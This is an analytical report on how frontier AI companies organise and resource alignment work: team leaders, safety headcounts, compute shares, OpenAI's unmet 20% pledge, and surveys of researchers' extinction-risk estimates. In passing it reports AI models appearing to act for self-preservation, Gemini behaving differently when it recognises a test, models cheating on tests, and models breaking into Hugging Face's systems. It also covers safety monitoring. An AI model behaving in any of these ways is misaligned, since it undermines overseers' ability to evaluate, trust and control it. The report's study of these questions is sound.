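Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team describes its purpose more bluntly than Anthropic's teams do on their pages. Shah and Farquhar call it the main group at the company "working directly on technical approaches to existential risk from AI systems". Rohin Shah leads the team, according to his profile on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. Anca Dragan is vice president of AI safety and alignment, and Nolan (2026) describes her as the company's head of that field in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

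The best public information on the reporting line is an older recruitment post, *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, which was online by April 2025. It lists Dragan, Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr as the leadership team. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was the executive sponsor. A sponsor is not necessarily a manager, and the arrangement may have changed since.

The team's research covers much of the same ground as Anthropic's, including interpretability, monitoring and scalable oversight (which DeepMind calls amplified oversight). A newer area, called Deep Alignment, reflects a change in its members' expectations. The team used to avoid working on problems with current Gemini models, Google's main AI systems, because it thought they were a poor guide to future risks. It now thinks that today's models may resemble the systems that will substantially speed up AI research,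 and it wants to be ready in case near-future Gemini models drive that research. Shah and Farquhar don't give a probability for this, but they consider it likely enough to change what people work on.

The team also investigates whether alarming behaviour really reflects misalignment. In one case, researchers found that a model's apparent attempts at self-preservation came from ambiguous instructions. In another, Gemini behaved worse when it recognised an evaluation, because it took the exercise as a test of strategic ability, not of alignment. Both results make the behaviour less alarming, and the team's willingness to publish them makes its more worrying findings somewhat more credible.

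Shah and Farquhar write that the team's Frontier Safety work "drives internal governance for severe risks". This work includes Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which they say was the first at any company to have a section on misalignment. They also credit it with getting Google to begin developing safeguards well before it needed them. This is the team's assessment of its own influence, which is different from a right to stop a release. Under the February 2025 version of the framework, corporate governance bodies such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council approve the response to dangerous capabilities. How often these bodies have delayed a model is not public.

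Many teams across Google now work on severe risks, so it is hard to say where that work begins and ends. Only some of the people on these teams work on misalignment. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an outside directory of safety research, lists one group that works on loss of control and another that works on mitigations such as banning accounts and training models to refuse requests.

Google may also have moved some of its safety staff in the summer of 2026. 0dev's *Google moves AI responsibility team out of DeepMind* reported in August that the AI Responsibility team was moving to a corporate department focused on policy, while teams for model behaviour, privacy and security stayed at DeepMind. Some people at the company reportedly feared that the team would lose independence and direct contact with model developers. 0dev is a small website, so its report is weak evidence for a reorganisation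 at a company of Google's size. If the report is right, Google moved this team away from model development in the same summer that OpenAI moved its safety teams into research.

### Meta and xAI

Summer Yue is Meta's director of alignment and risk, according to Mowshowitz, who listed Yue among the signatories of the July letter. The title suggests that one person is responsible both for making models behave as intended and for assessing their dangers, but it doesn't show how many people Yue manages, who Yue reports to, or whether Yue can delay a release. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, also signed, so at least one very senior colleague shares some of the concern behind the letter.

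Under the Frontier AI Framework it published in February 2025, Meta would not release a model it rated high risk and would stop developing one it rated critical. That version covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not misalignment, so an alignment director would have had few rules to invoke if a model started deceiving its developers.

Even less is public about xAI. SpaceX now owns the company, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes. In a draft safety framework of February 2025, xAI said it intended to make particular people responsible for particular risks, but it did not name them. xAI has no publicly known head of alignment, and the change of ownership makes it harder to guess who would make the final decision on a release.

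Mowshowitz calls xAI the only company conspicuously missing from the July letter. Its staff may be less worried than people elsewhere, they may expect signing to damage their careers, or nobody may have circulated the letter there. Entrepreneur discusses the departures of two xAI co-founders in February 2026 alongside resignations by worried researchers at other companies, but it gives no safety-related reason for either departure, so neither counts as evidence of concern.

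### The leading Chinese developers

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu train models that compete with those of American companies. None of the four is known to have named a head of alignment or published a reporting line for one.

Alignment teams at Chinese companies are harder to identify because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A company's *anquan* team may work on network security, data protection or forbidden content. China's 2023 rules on generative AI make providers responsible for the content their services produce, so every large Chinese developer has a reason to employ people with "safety" in their job titles, whatever its staff think about loss of control.

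The sixteen original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, included Zhipu, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework and to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry it out. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a domestic set of commitments from China's AI Industry Alliance. These include building an organisation to manage safety risks and testing models by attacking them. Both sets of commitments are voluntary, and neither requires a company to tell the public who does its safety work.

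Securities filings could fill part of the gap. Alibaba has shares listed in New York and Hong Kong, and Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so both face legal liability for what they tell investors. Their filings are a sensible place to look for information about committees and responsible directors, but are much less likely to show what researchers say to each other about superintelligence.

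Individual employees rarely discuss the subject in public. Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that he was positive about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society, according to Reuters. His main concern was that AI would take over people's jobs within 10 to 20 years, not that people would lose control of it. The July letter provides no evidence of Chinese employees' views either, because they had little reason to sign a request for the US government to act.

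Marks writes that "AI developers" believe their technology could cause human extinction, but the evidence for this comes almost entirely from American companies and London-based Google DeepMind. Researchers in Beijing and Hangzhou may well share this belief, but outsiders have very little evidence to check whether they do. They read many of the same papers and see similar behaviour in their own models.

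### Inferring beliefs from an organisation chart

An organization chart can show that a company pays people to work on misalignment and how many managers are between them and the chief executive. It also helps in judging testimony, such as that of Marks and Hubinger, by showing whether the speakers work in the same department. If an Anthropic alignment researcher, a Meta product engineer and an xAI executive all described the same fear, that would be much stronger evidence of shared concern than three statements from one department.

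Job descriptions are weak evidence of what a company's staff believe. Google's managers, for example, are willing to let a DeepMind team say publicly that it works on existential risk. But such teams attract worried people, so the description doesn't show what the far larger number of staff who build, sell and maintain Gemini think.

The existence of a team is an even weaker guide to what executives believe. A company might set one up because its leaders fear extinction, but it might also do so to recruit researchers who fear it, satisfy a regulator or keep the promise it made in Seoul. There is also a commercial reason, since customers will not pay for an agent that ignores their instructions or attacks somebody else's servers. A company with no visible alignment team may still employ many engineers who worry about misalignment. They may find it harder to speak up without colleagues whose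 job is to raise the subject, and journalists would find it harder to know whom to call.

The table lists what is publicly known about each company. "Not disclosed" means that no public source is known.

| Company | Main group and leader | Reports to | Who decides on releases | Signed in Seoul, 2024 | Source for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment Science, Evan Hubinger; Interpretability, Chris Olah | Not disclosed | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2024 policy) | Yes | The Next Web, September 2026; Mowshowitz, July 2026 |
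| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety and Alignment Team, Rohin Shah; wider organisation, Anca Dragan | Not disclosed; Shane Legg was executive sponsor by April 2025 | Governance bodies approve responses to dangerous capabilities (2025 framework) | Yes | *Rohin Shah*, undated; Nolan, July 2026 |
| Meta | Alignment and risk, Summer Yue | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes | Mowshowitz, July 2026 |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes | None |
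| Zhipu | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes | None |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No | None |

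## Counts of safety staff and resources

Safety teams are small compared with the companies they belong to, but published counts of their staff vary. Estimates for OpenAI alone run from 15 people to about 200, probably because the people counting define safety work differently. Figures for computing power are scarcer. OpenAI promised Superalignment a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 and reportedly delivered very little of it. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research computing during one week of July 2026.

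### Two counts of people

In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published a count of safety staff at four companies in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, calling it "a rough estimate". According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, Olson found about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. Mentat adds that the column doesn't make clear how the staff were counted or what qualifies as a safety role. The 373 may therefore include people who ban abusive accounts as well as alignment researchers.

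Individual companies also differ widely from the average. Mentat cites reports of two or three safety staff at xAI and roughly 200 at OpenAI. If Olson's total includes those figures, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them, and OpenAI has more safety staff than either. Yet Jacob Coxon thought Anthropic's employees understood the risks better than OpenAI's did. Both could be true if many of OpenAI's 200 safety staff protect ChatGPT's users from present-day harms.

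Stephen McAleese counted a narrower group worldwide. In 2025 he estimated that the equivalent of about 600 full-time researchers worked on technical AI safety, and another 500 people on policy, governance and advocacy. He listed about 70 organisations doing technical work, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and made what he called an intuitive guess at the size of each. For the large companies he relied partly on their research agendas and papers. He estimated 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta.

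Commenters thought the company figures were too low, and one said Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese agreed that he might be undercounting. The companies had grown quickly, and employees who do safety work part-time could add up to the equivalent of many full-time researchers. Papers are also an unreliable measure of some kinds of alignment work, since a researcher who spends a year making the next Gemini model more honest may publish nothing about it.

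Another commenter noticed that McAleese kept revising his estimates upward. In 2022 he had put the number of technical safety researchers in 2016 below 50, and by 2025 he put it above 100. The commenter suggested that the true current total might likewise be 50–100% higher than his latest estimate, or 900 to 1,200 people. McAleese replied that he had added more organisations and switched to a simpler model, which gives each organisation its present size in every year since its founding. The added organisations suggest that his lists are incomplete. But the simpler model inflates only the early years, so the size of past revisions doesn't reliably indicate how large the undercount is today. The model also makes the field's growth, which McAleese put at 21% a year, look slower than it was.

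### What to divide by

LinkedIn listed 26,259 employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in July 2026. Dividing Olson's 373 by that number gives 1.4% instead of 3.4%. This is only an illustration, because the dates and companies differ. Hiring explains some of the gap, since OpenAI was reportedly planning in March to nearly double its workforce during the year. But for hiring to explain all of it, these three companies would have had to grow to more than twice the earlier total for four companies within about four months. The two totals probably also include different people, since LinkedIn relies on what its users enter and can include contractors and former employees.

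The table combines both counts of safety staff with both totals.

| People counted as safety staff | Share of 11,000 employees (Olson) | Share of 26,259 employees (LinkedIn) |
|---|---|---|
| 85 technical researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (McAleese, 2025) | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 373 full-time safety staff at those three companies and xAI (Olson, March 2026) | 3.4% | 1.4% |

The highest share is about ten times the lowest, and a broader definition could raise it further. If safety staff include every engineer who does work like that of OpenAI's Agent Safety team, 3.4% may be far too low.

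The percentage of a company's staff who work on safety can also fall without any cut to safety work, because the company is hiring for other roles. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found a fast increase in openings for "go-to-market" roles, which involve selling a product. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, all technical, including 100 safety researchers. If it then hires 2,000 salespeople, safety researchers fall from 10% to 3.3% of the workforce, even though they are doing the same work. The percentage of technical staff who work on safety would be a better measure of research priorities, but outsiders rarely know how many technical staff a company has.

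Papers are easier to count than staff, and *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compares companies' publications with their reputations in the AI safety community, where Anthropic usually ranks first and the leading Chinese developers last. Readers listed many Anthropic alignment posts that the count had missed, and the author agreed to add them. A commenter also pointed out that the companies keep most of their work on language model capabilities private, while Google DeepMind publishes a lot of ordinary science. Safety therefore probably makes up a larger share of publications than of research, and the size of the gap differs between companies.

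### The 20% pledge

When OpenAI announced Superalignment in July 2023, it promised the effort "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years", meaning computing power. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the company never delivered it. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said that its allocation, set in quarterly budgets, never came close to 20%, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. His sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, who co-led the team, had written publicly on leaving that "Sometimes we were struggling for compute".

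Five sources said the team's trouble got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, its other leader, voted with the board to fire Sam Altman and Altman returned within days. If so, the team may have suffered partly because Sutskever, its strongest advocate, had lost his influence. But another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start, which would make it more likely that OpenAI's leaders had never given the work the priority they announced.

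OpenAI apparently never told the team how to calculate the 20%. One source said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. An April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz found that the team got only 1–2% of the company's computing power, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

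On the last of the three readings, 1–2% would have been on schedule. An even spread would have given the team about 4% of the promised base in the ten months before OpenAI dissolved it, so the team received less than half of what it was owed on that reading, assuming that both percentages refer to the same total. On the most generous reading, it received at most a tenth.

Even if OpenAI had fully kept its promise, the computing power it promised would soon have become a small share of its total. Josh You finds in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on computing triples each year. If its computing power had grown at the same rate, 20% of its 2023 capacity would have been 6.7% of its capacity in 2024, 2.2% in 2025 and 0.7% in 2026. For safety research to keep pace, a company has to promise a share of its future computing power.

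The refused requests for GPUs are better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than the missing percentage. The team had about 25 people by the end and still had experiments it could not run, so a lack of researchers does not explain the shortfall. GPUs were scarce for everyone, so it would help to know how often other teams' requests failed. The refusals are evidence about the executives who made them, not about the researchers, who were plainly worried enough to spend their careers on the problem.

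### Computing figures from 2026

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development computing between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company published the estimate on 17 September 2026 with other measurements of its AI development. No comparable figure is known for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

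The 6% is a share of the computing power used for research and development, which excludes the power used to serve customers. If research and development took half of Anthropic's total, safety's share of the total would be 3%. The 6% also covers only one week, so a large training run could have lowered it, or a round of tests before a release could have raised it.

A small percentage can still be a lot of money. You puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went on research and development and the July week was typical, safety work used about $300 million that quarter. Both assumptions could easily be wrong, but the sum would still be substantial unless this estimate is many times too high.

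IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reported that Anthropic cautioned against treating the share of computing power spent on safety research as a measure of effort, because such research usually needs much less of it than frontier training does. The point is reasonable, though also convenient for the company. Someone studying the inside of a finished model may need few chips for weeks of work, while training the next model can occupy thousands for months. Anthropic could therefore double its number of alignment researchers with little change in that share.

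Headcounts are becoming less informative as AI takes over more of the work. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Some safety work also needs fewer people because of automation. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and humans review only the 50 or so with the highest priority. A company could greatly expand this kind of monitoring without hiring anyone.

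OpenAI has published another 20% figure, unrelated to the old pledge. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) reports that the company's expanded monitoring uses computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference (running a trained model) that it covers. It covers everything the Astra model does, as well as training and tests in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. OpenAI did not say what share of its total computing is covered. If a quarter were, the monitoring would use the equivalent of 5% of the total. This computing is used to catch misbehaviour as it happens, not for long-term research like Superalignment's.

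In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies publish how they divide their computing power. Each company would log every job on its chips, with details such as the GPU-hours, the user and the model, and classify the job as capabilities work or something else. They estimate that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of all computing, the system could detect a fall in capabilities research from 66% of computing to 20%, as in their example, but could not reliably detect a rise in safety research from 3% to 5%.

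### What a share reveals about concern

A company worried about misalignment might still have few alignment staff, because few people have the skills. If all 600 researchers in McAleese's count worked at the four companies in Olson's count, they would make up only about 5.5% of the 11,000 employees. But these companies employ thousands of capable engineers and could train some of them in alignment research. A shortage of skilled people therefore explains a slow rise in the share of alignment staff better than it explains a share that stays low for years.

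Staff outside the safety teams may also do relevant work. An engineer on another team who notices a model cheating on its tests and fixes the reward that encouraged it has done alignment research. Most counts leave out this work, and the omission is largest at companies that have spread safety work through their research teams, as OpenAI did in 2026.

A high share can overstate concern about misalignment, since a company that hires more fraud investigators raises its safety headcount even if nobody there becomes more worried about misalignment. OpenAI's monitoring is more relevant because it looks for misbehaviour by the models themselves. But after the attack on Hugging Face, fear of lawsuits and lost customers would have been reason enough to pay for it.

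Spending on safety is more revealing when it is clear what the company gave up. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power between capabilities research, safety research and customers. In one version, catastrophe has a 75% probability if development goes at full speed. Moving computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers this to 51%, and also cutting capabilities research lowers it by no more than one further percentage point. These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on Gan's assumptions about how well safety research works. But the model distinguishes between taking chips from customers, which reduces their service, and taking chips from capabilities research, which delays new models. A single figure like Anthropic's 6% does not show this difference. Some safety work, such as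 training agents to follow instructions, involves little sacrifice of either kind because customers want it anyway.

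## Surveys of researchers and company employees

Nobody appears to have published a survey that sampled from a frontier developer's full staff list. Two expert surveys include some company employees, but one has no separate published results for those employees' views on catastrophe, and the other included no question about it. Much larger surveys cover AI researchers in general. In one, about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. In another, the typical researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. These results are compatible, because a researcher can give that estimate and still worry more about something else.

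### Expert panels that include company employees

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members make forecasts about AI roughly once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel had 339 experts at its launch in 2025, 76 of whom worked in the AI industry. Twenty of those 76 were at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chipmaker Nvidia.

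To recruit industry members, the organisers listed 1,640 people who had contributed to frontier models or worked at well-funded AI companies. Of these, 57 joined, or about 3.5%. The figure of 76 is higher because it counts people by their current employer, so it includes some whom the organisers had originally listed as academics.

Employees of the top AI labs were about 40% as likely as other invitees to answer the first survey, making up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered. The organisers defined such ties broadly, including anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or existential risk. They weighted the answers to correct for both imbalances, and the results barely changed. But weighting corrects for the low response from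 lab employees only if those who answered think much like those who didn't.

The panel's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, covered catastrophe, which the organisers defined as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's forecasts of an AI-related catastrophe in two scenarios. If progress is slow and AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, the median forecast is a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the forecasts are 1%, 5% and 10% by the same years.

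The overall risk therefore depends heavily on how likely each scenario is. In 2025, LEAP experts on average gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario. If the risk in the moderate scenario lies between the risks in the other two, the overall chance of catastrophe by 2100 is roughly 4–8%. This estimate is rough because it mixes averages and medians from surveys about a year apart.

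It may also be too low, because LEAP's members have underestimated AI progress before. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved 5, but the institute had also found that experts underestimated progress on other tests. If they also underestimated progress when judging the scenarios, the forecasts for rapid progress deserve more attention than the rest.

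LEAP's definition of catastrophe fits misalignment poorly. An engineered pandemic could meet the threshold without any misalignment, while a permanent loss of control that killed few people would not. Other definitions include much less severe events. *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses (which a single hurricane can cause), or intangible damage on the scale of civilisation. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe within five years. The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance by 2050 to a smaller event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

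The Forecasting Research Institute did not give separate figures for company employees in its summary of the ninth survey. In the panel's first three surveys, industry employees differed little from other experts, but the questions were about AI's progress and effects on society, not catastrophe. Separate figures would still reveal little about the leading companies, because the panel has only 20 of their employees. If all 20 answered and half put the risk above 10%, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points. Twenty people are also far too few to compare the five companies with one another.

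*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) came closer to sampling staff directly. The team listed companies that develop or apply frontier models, then chose research and engineering staff at random from each. They compared these employees with economists, AI policy researchers, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The survey took eight hours on average, and the team paid experts $100 an hour. Of the 4,866 experts contacted, 147 finished it, including 30 from AI companies. The team kept the 27 company employees who met its criteria.

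The questions covered AI progress, the economy and policy. In most of its analyses, the team combined the 27 employees with 25 policy researchers. Assuming rapid AI progress, the combined group expected the American economy to grow by 5.3% a year in the late 2040s, while economists expected 3.5%. Without that assumption, the combined group expected 3.0% and economists 2.5%. Company employees may therefore expect more growth from advanced AI than economists do, though the policy researchers could account for some of the difference. These forecasts don't show whether the employees also expect AI to escape human control.

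### The 3% and the 5%

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey by a team at University College London (UCL) that asked researchers to describe their worries in their own words. The team found 165,226 people who had written AI papers on an online preprint archive and invited a random selection of 99,516. The survey ran in June and July 2024, and the team first reported on it in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). The team analysed responses from 4,260 people, about 4.3% of those invited. The published response rate is 7.6% because it counts everyone who started the survey.

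One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories and placed 3.4% of them under existential risk. The most common category was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

Researchers worried about misalignment were not necessarily counted in the existential risk category, because the team had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%) and for humans losing agency or meaning through automation (1.0%). Together the three categories come to at most 8.4%, since the team could place one answer in several. That is still a small minority, but more than twice the figure the team emphasised.

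Karanam, who read and sorted most of the survey answers, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure was consistent between academia and industry. This is the most direct comparison available between the two groups, but it is weak evidence about frontier developers. Only 23% of respondents worked in industry or government, so the industry figure probably rests on fewer than 30 people who named existential risk. "Industry" also includes every firm with an AI researcher, so an engineer who trains weed-detection models for a tractor company counts as much as someone at OpenAI.

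The figure may be higher at frontier developers. About 5% of researchers who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't, and many people at companies that openly aim to build AGI presumably think it is coming. But respondents from firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

AI Impacts asked for probabilities instead. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues for AI research, and offered them $50 to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which explains how the survey worked, puts the response rate at 15%, or 2,778 people. Each respondent answered one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts assigned the versions at random:

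| Cause and date in the question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances, with no date | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, with no date | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% |

As in the 2022 survey, the narrower question about loss of control got the higher median. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain this. Mentioning loss of control probably made disaster easier to imagine. The third version covers only the next century, so its median should also have been lower than the first version's, but the two were the same.

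The survey also included a separate question about "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)", for which the median was again 5%. About 95% or more of the 2,778 respondents answered each of the two kinds of question, although only about a quarter answered the third version in the table.

The UCL and AI Impacts results could both come from the same people. For example, a thousand researchers might all think that AI has a 5% chance of wiping out humanity and a 90% chance of filling politics with false information. If they were asked for their greatest worry, as in the UCL survey, they could all reasonably say misinformation, and 0% would name extinction. The median would still be 5% if they were asked for the probability of extinction, as in the AI Impacts survey.

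An open question tends to bring out whatever a researcher has been thinking about recently, whereas a question about extinction raises the idea with people who may never have considered it. In the AI Impacts survey, respondents who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that people who were already worried did not produce the result, as AI Impacts argues, but it also suggests that many respondents made up a number on the spot.

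Another way of asking can produce far lower numbers. In a 2023 study by Karger and others, which AI Impacts discusses, some participants first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were almost a million times lower than other participants'. AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents meant anything so small. Nobody seems to have repeated the result, and the AI researchers who had thought most about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities than the rest. Still, because wording can change the estimates so much, they are a poor basis for saying that one company's staff are twice as worried as another's.

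The 5% figure supports the weakest version of the shared-concern claim, that researchers think catastrophe is possible. The 3% figure bears on a stronger version, that they consider it the most important problem. Someone who regards misalignment as a serious risk might hold a view anywhere between these two, and neither survey included a question that would identify such people.

A survey reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) found that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Support for a slowdown is a different measure from concern about misalignment. People can want a slowdown because they fear for their jobs, and people who fear extinction can oppose one because they expect a less careful country to take the lead.

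### What critics say about the two large surveys

O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treated AI researchers as though their expertise let them predict the future. They argue that asking for a probability hides researchers' uncertainty and the variety of their concerns. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

Others have criticised who was surveyed. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, who noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers at those conferences might well have emphasised present-day harms more. Mitchell ignored her own invitation to the survey, and suspected that those who replied would tend to be junior or "keen to have their voices heard".

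AI Impacts tried to keep people's views from affecting whether they took part, so its invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of people who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. AI Impacts concedes that "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" is vague, and that respondents may have put much of their 5% on outcomes short of extinction. Newspaper headlines about a 5% chance of extinction therefore probably overstate what these researchers believe.

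It criticizes the UCL survey for having a much lower response rate, not reporting any attempt to measure how non-respondents differed, and leaving out about a fifth of the completed surveys. The UCL team says it used only completed surveys whose respondents had ticked a consent box, which may explain the exclusions. The team did not pay respondents, so they needed some other reason to answer, such as an interest in the social effects of AI.

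AI Impacts has the stronger argument about how the survey was conducted. But UCL's open question avoids prompting respondents to think about extinction, and a higher response rate would not have given AI Impacts that advantage. Respondents answered the two surveys in 2023 and 2024, well before models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and either group might answer differently now.

### Surveys of people who already worry about AI

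Some smaller surveys of people who work on AI risk produced much higher numbers. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people and received 44 replies. He wrote to his institute's researchers and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind and three other organisations passed the questions on to colleagues who worked on long-term AI topics.

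Bensinger's second question addressed misalignment more directly than any question in the larger surveys. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was about 30%. "Drastically worse" includes more than extinction, so this figure is not directly comparable with AI Impacts' 5%.

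Respondents could name their employer, but the 44 replies came from seven groups, an average of about six each, which is too few to show whether OpenAI's researchers were more worried than DeepMind's. The survey also left out everyone at those companies who worked on something else.

A February 2026 summit survey of 59 people, also selected for their concern, found a median risk estimate of 25%. The two figures are close, but the respondents came from overlapping professional circles, and the organisers had similar reasons to approach them. The figures suggest that people who devote their careers to the problem typically put the risk in the tens of percent, but they don't show what a pretraining engineer or a salesperson would say.

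Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), grouping them into AI safety researchers, academics and industry professionals. Field asked how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety and how they reacted to its arguments. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off.

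Field found that people who knew little about AI safety tended to worry little about it. Learning the arguments may make people worried, or worried people may be more likely to read them. If learning is the cause, concern could spread beyond the alignment teams at companies where staff discuss the subject every day, but if worried people simply read more, those conversations would change few minds. A single survey cannot separate the two explanations, but surveying new employees when they join and again a year later could.

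### How much non-response could hide

In all these surveys, the people who didn't reply could be very different from those who did. Suppose a share r of the people asked reply, and a share s of those who reply agree with some statement. The share of everyone asked who agree is then between rs, if none of the people who didn't reply agree, and rs + 1 − r, if all of them do.

Bensinger's response rate was 38% (r = 0.38). If 60% of those who replied had agreed that the risk was at least 10% (s = 0.60), true agreement among everyone he asked could be anywhere from 23% to 85%. The gap between the bounds is always 1 − r, here 62 percentage points, however many people take part. For AI Impacts it is 85 points. At least half of its respondents gave 5% or more, but if exactly half did, the share of everyone invited who would give that answer could be as low as 7.5% or as high as 92.5%.

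The table gives the distance between the bounds for each survey with a known number of people listed or invited.

| Survey | People listed or invited | Replies | Response rate | Distance between bounds | Company employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's industry list, 2025 (Murphy and colleagues) | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% | 96.5 points | 20 at five leading companies, some perhaps from other lists |
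| Experts in the 2026 economic survey (Karger and colleagues) | 4,866 | 147 | 3.0% | 97 points | 27 after exclusions, usually combined with policy researchers |
| UCL, 2024 (O'Donovan and colleagues) | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4.3% | 95.7 points | Industry only as a whole |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | About 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% | 85 points | Industry only as a whole |
| Bensinger, 2021 | About 117 | 44 | 38% | 62 points | Some, but about six replies per group |

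These bounds are the worst case, since they require everyone who didn't reply to hold the same view, which is very unlikely. It is more realistic to assume that worried people are k times as likely to reply as everyone else. If s is the share of respondents who are worried, the true share is then s / (s + k(1 − s)). In the Bensinger example, if worried people were twice as likely to reply, the true share would be 43% instead of 60%. About 53% of worried people would have replied, compared with 27% of the others.

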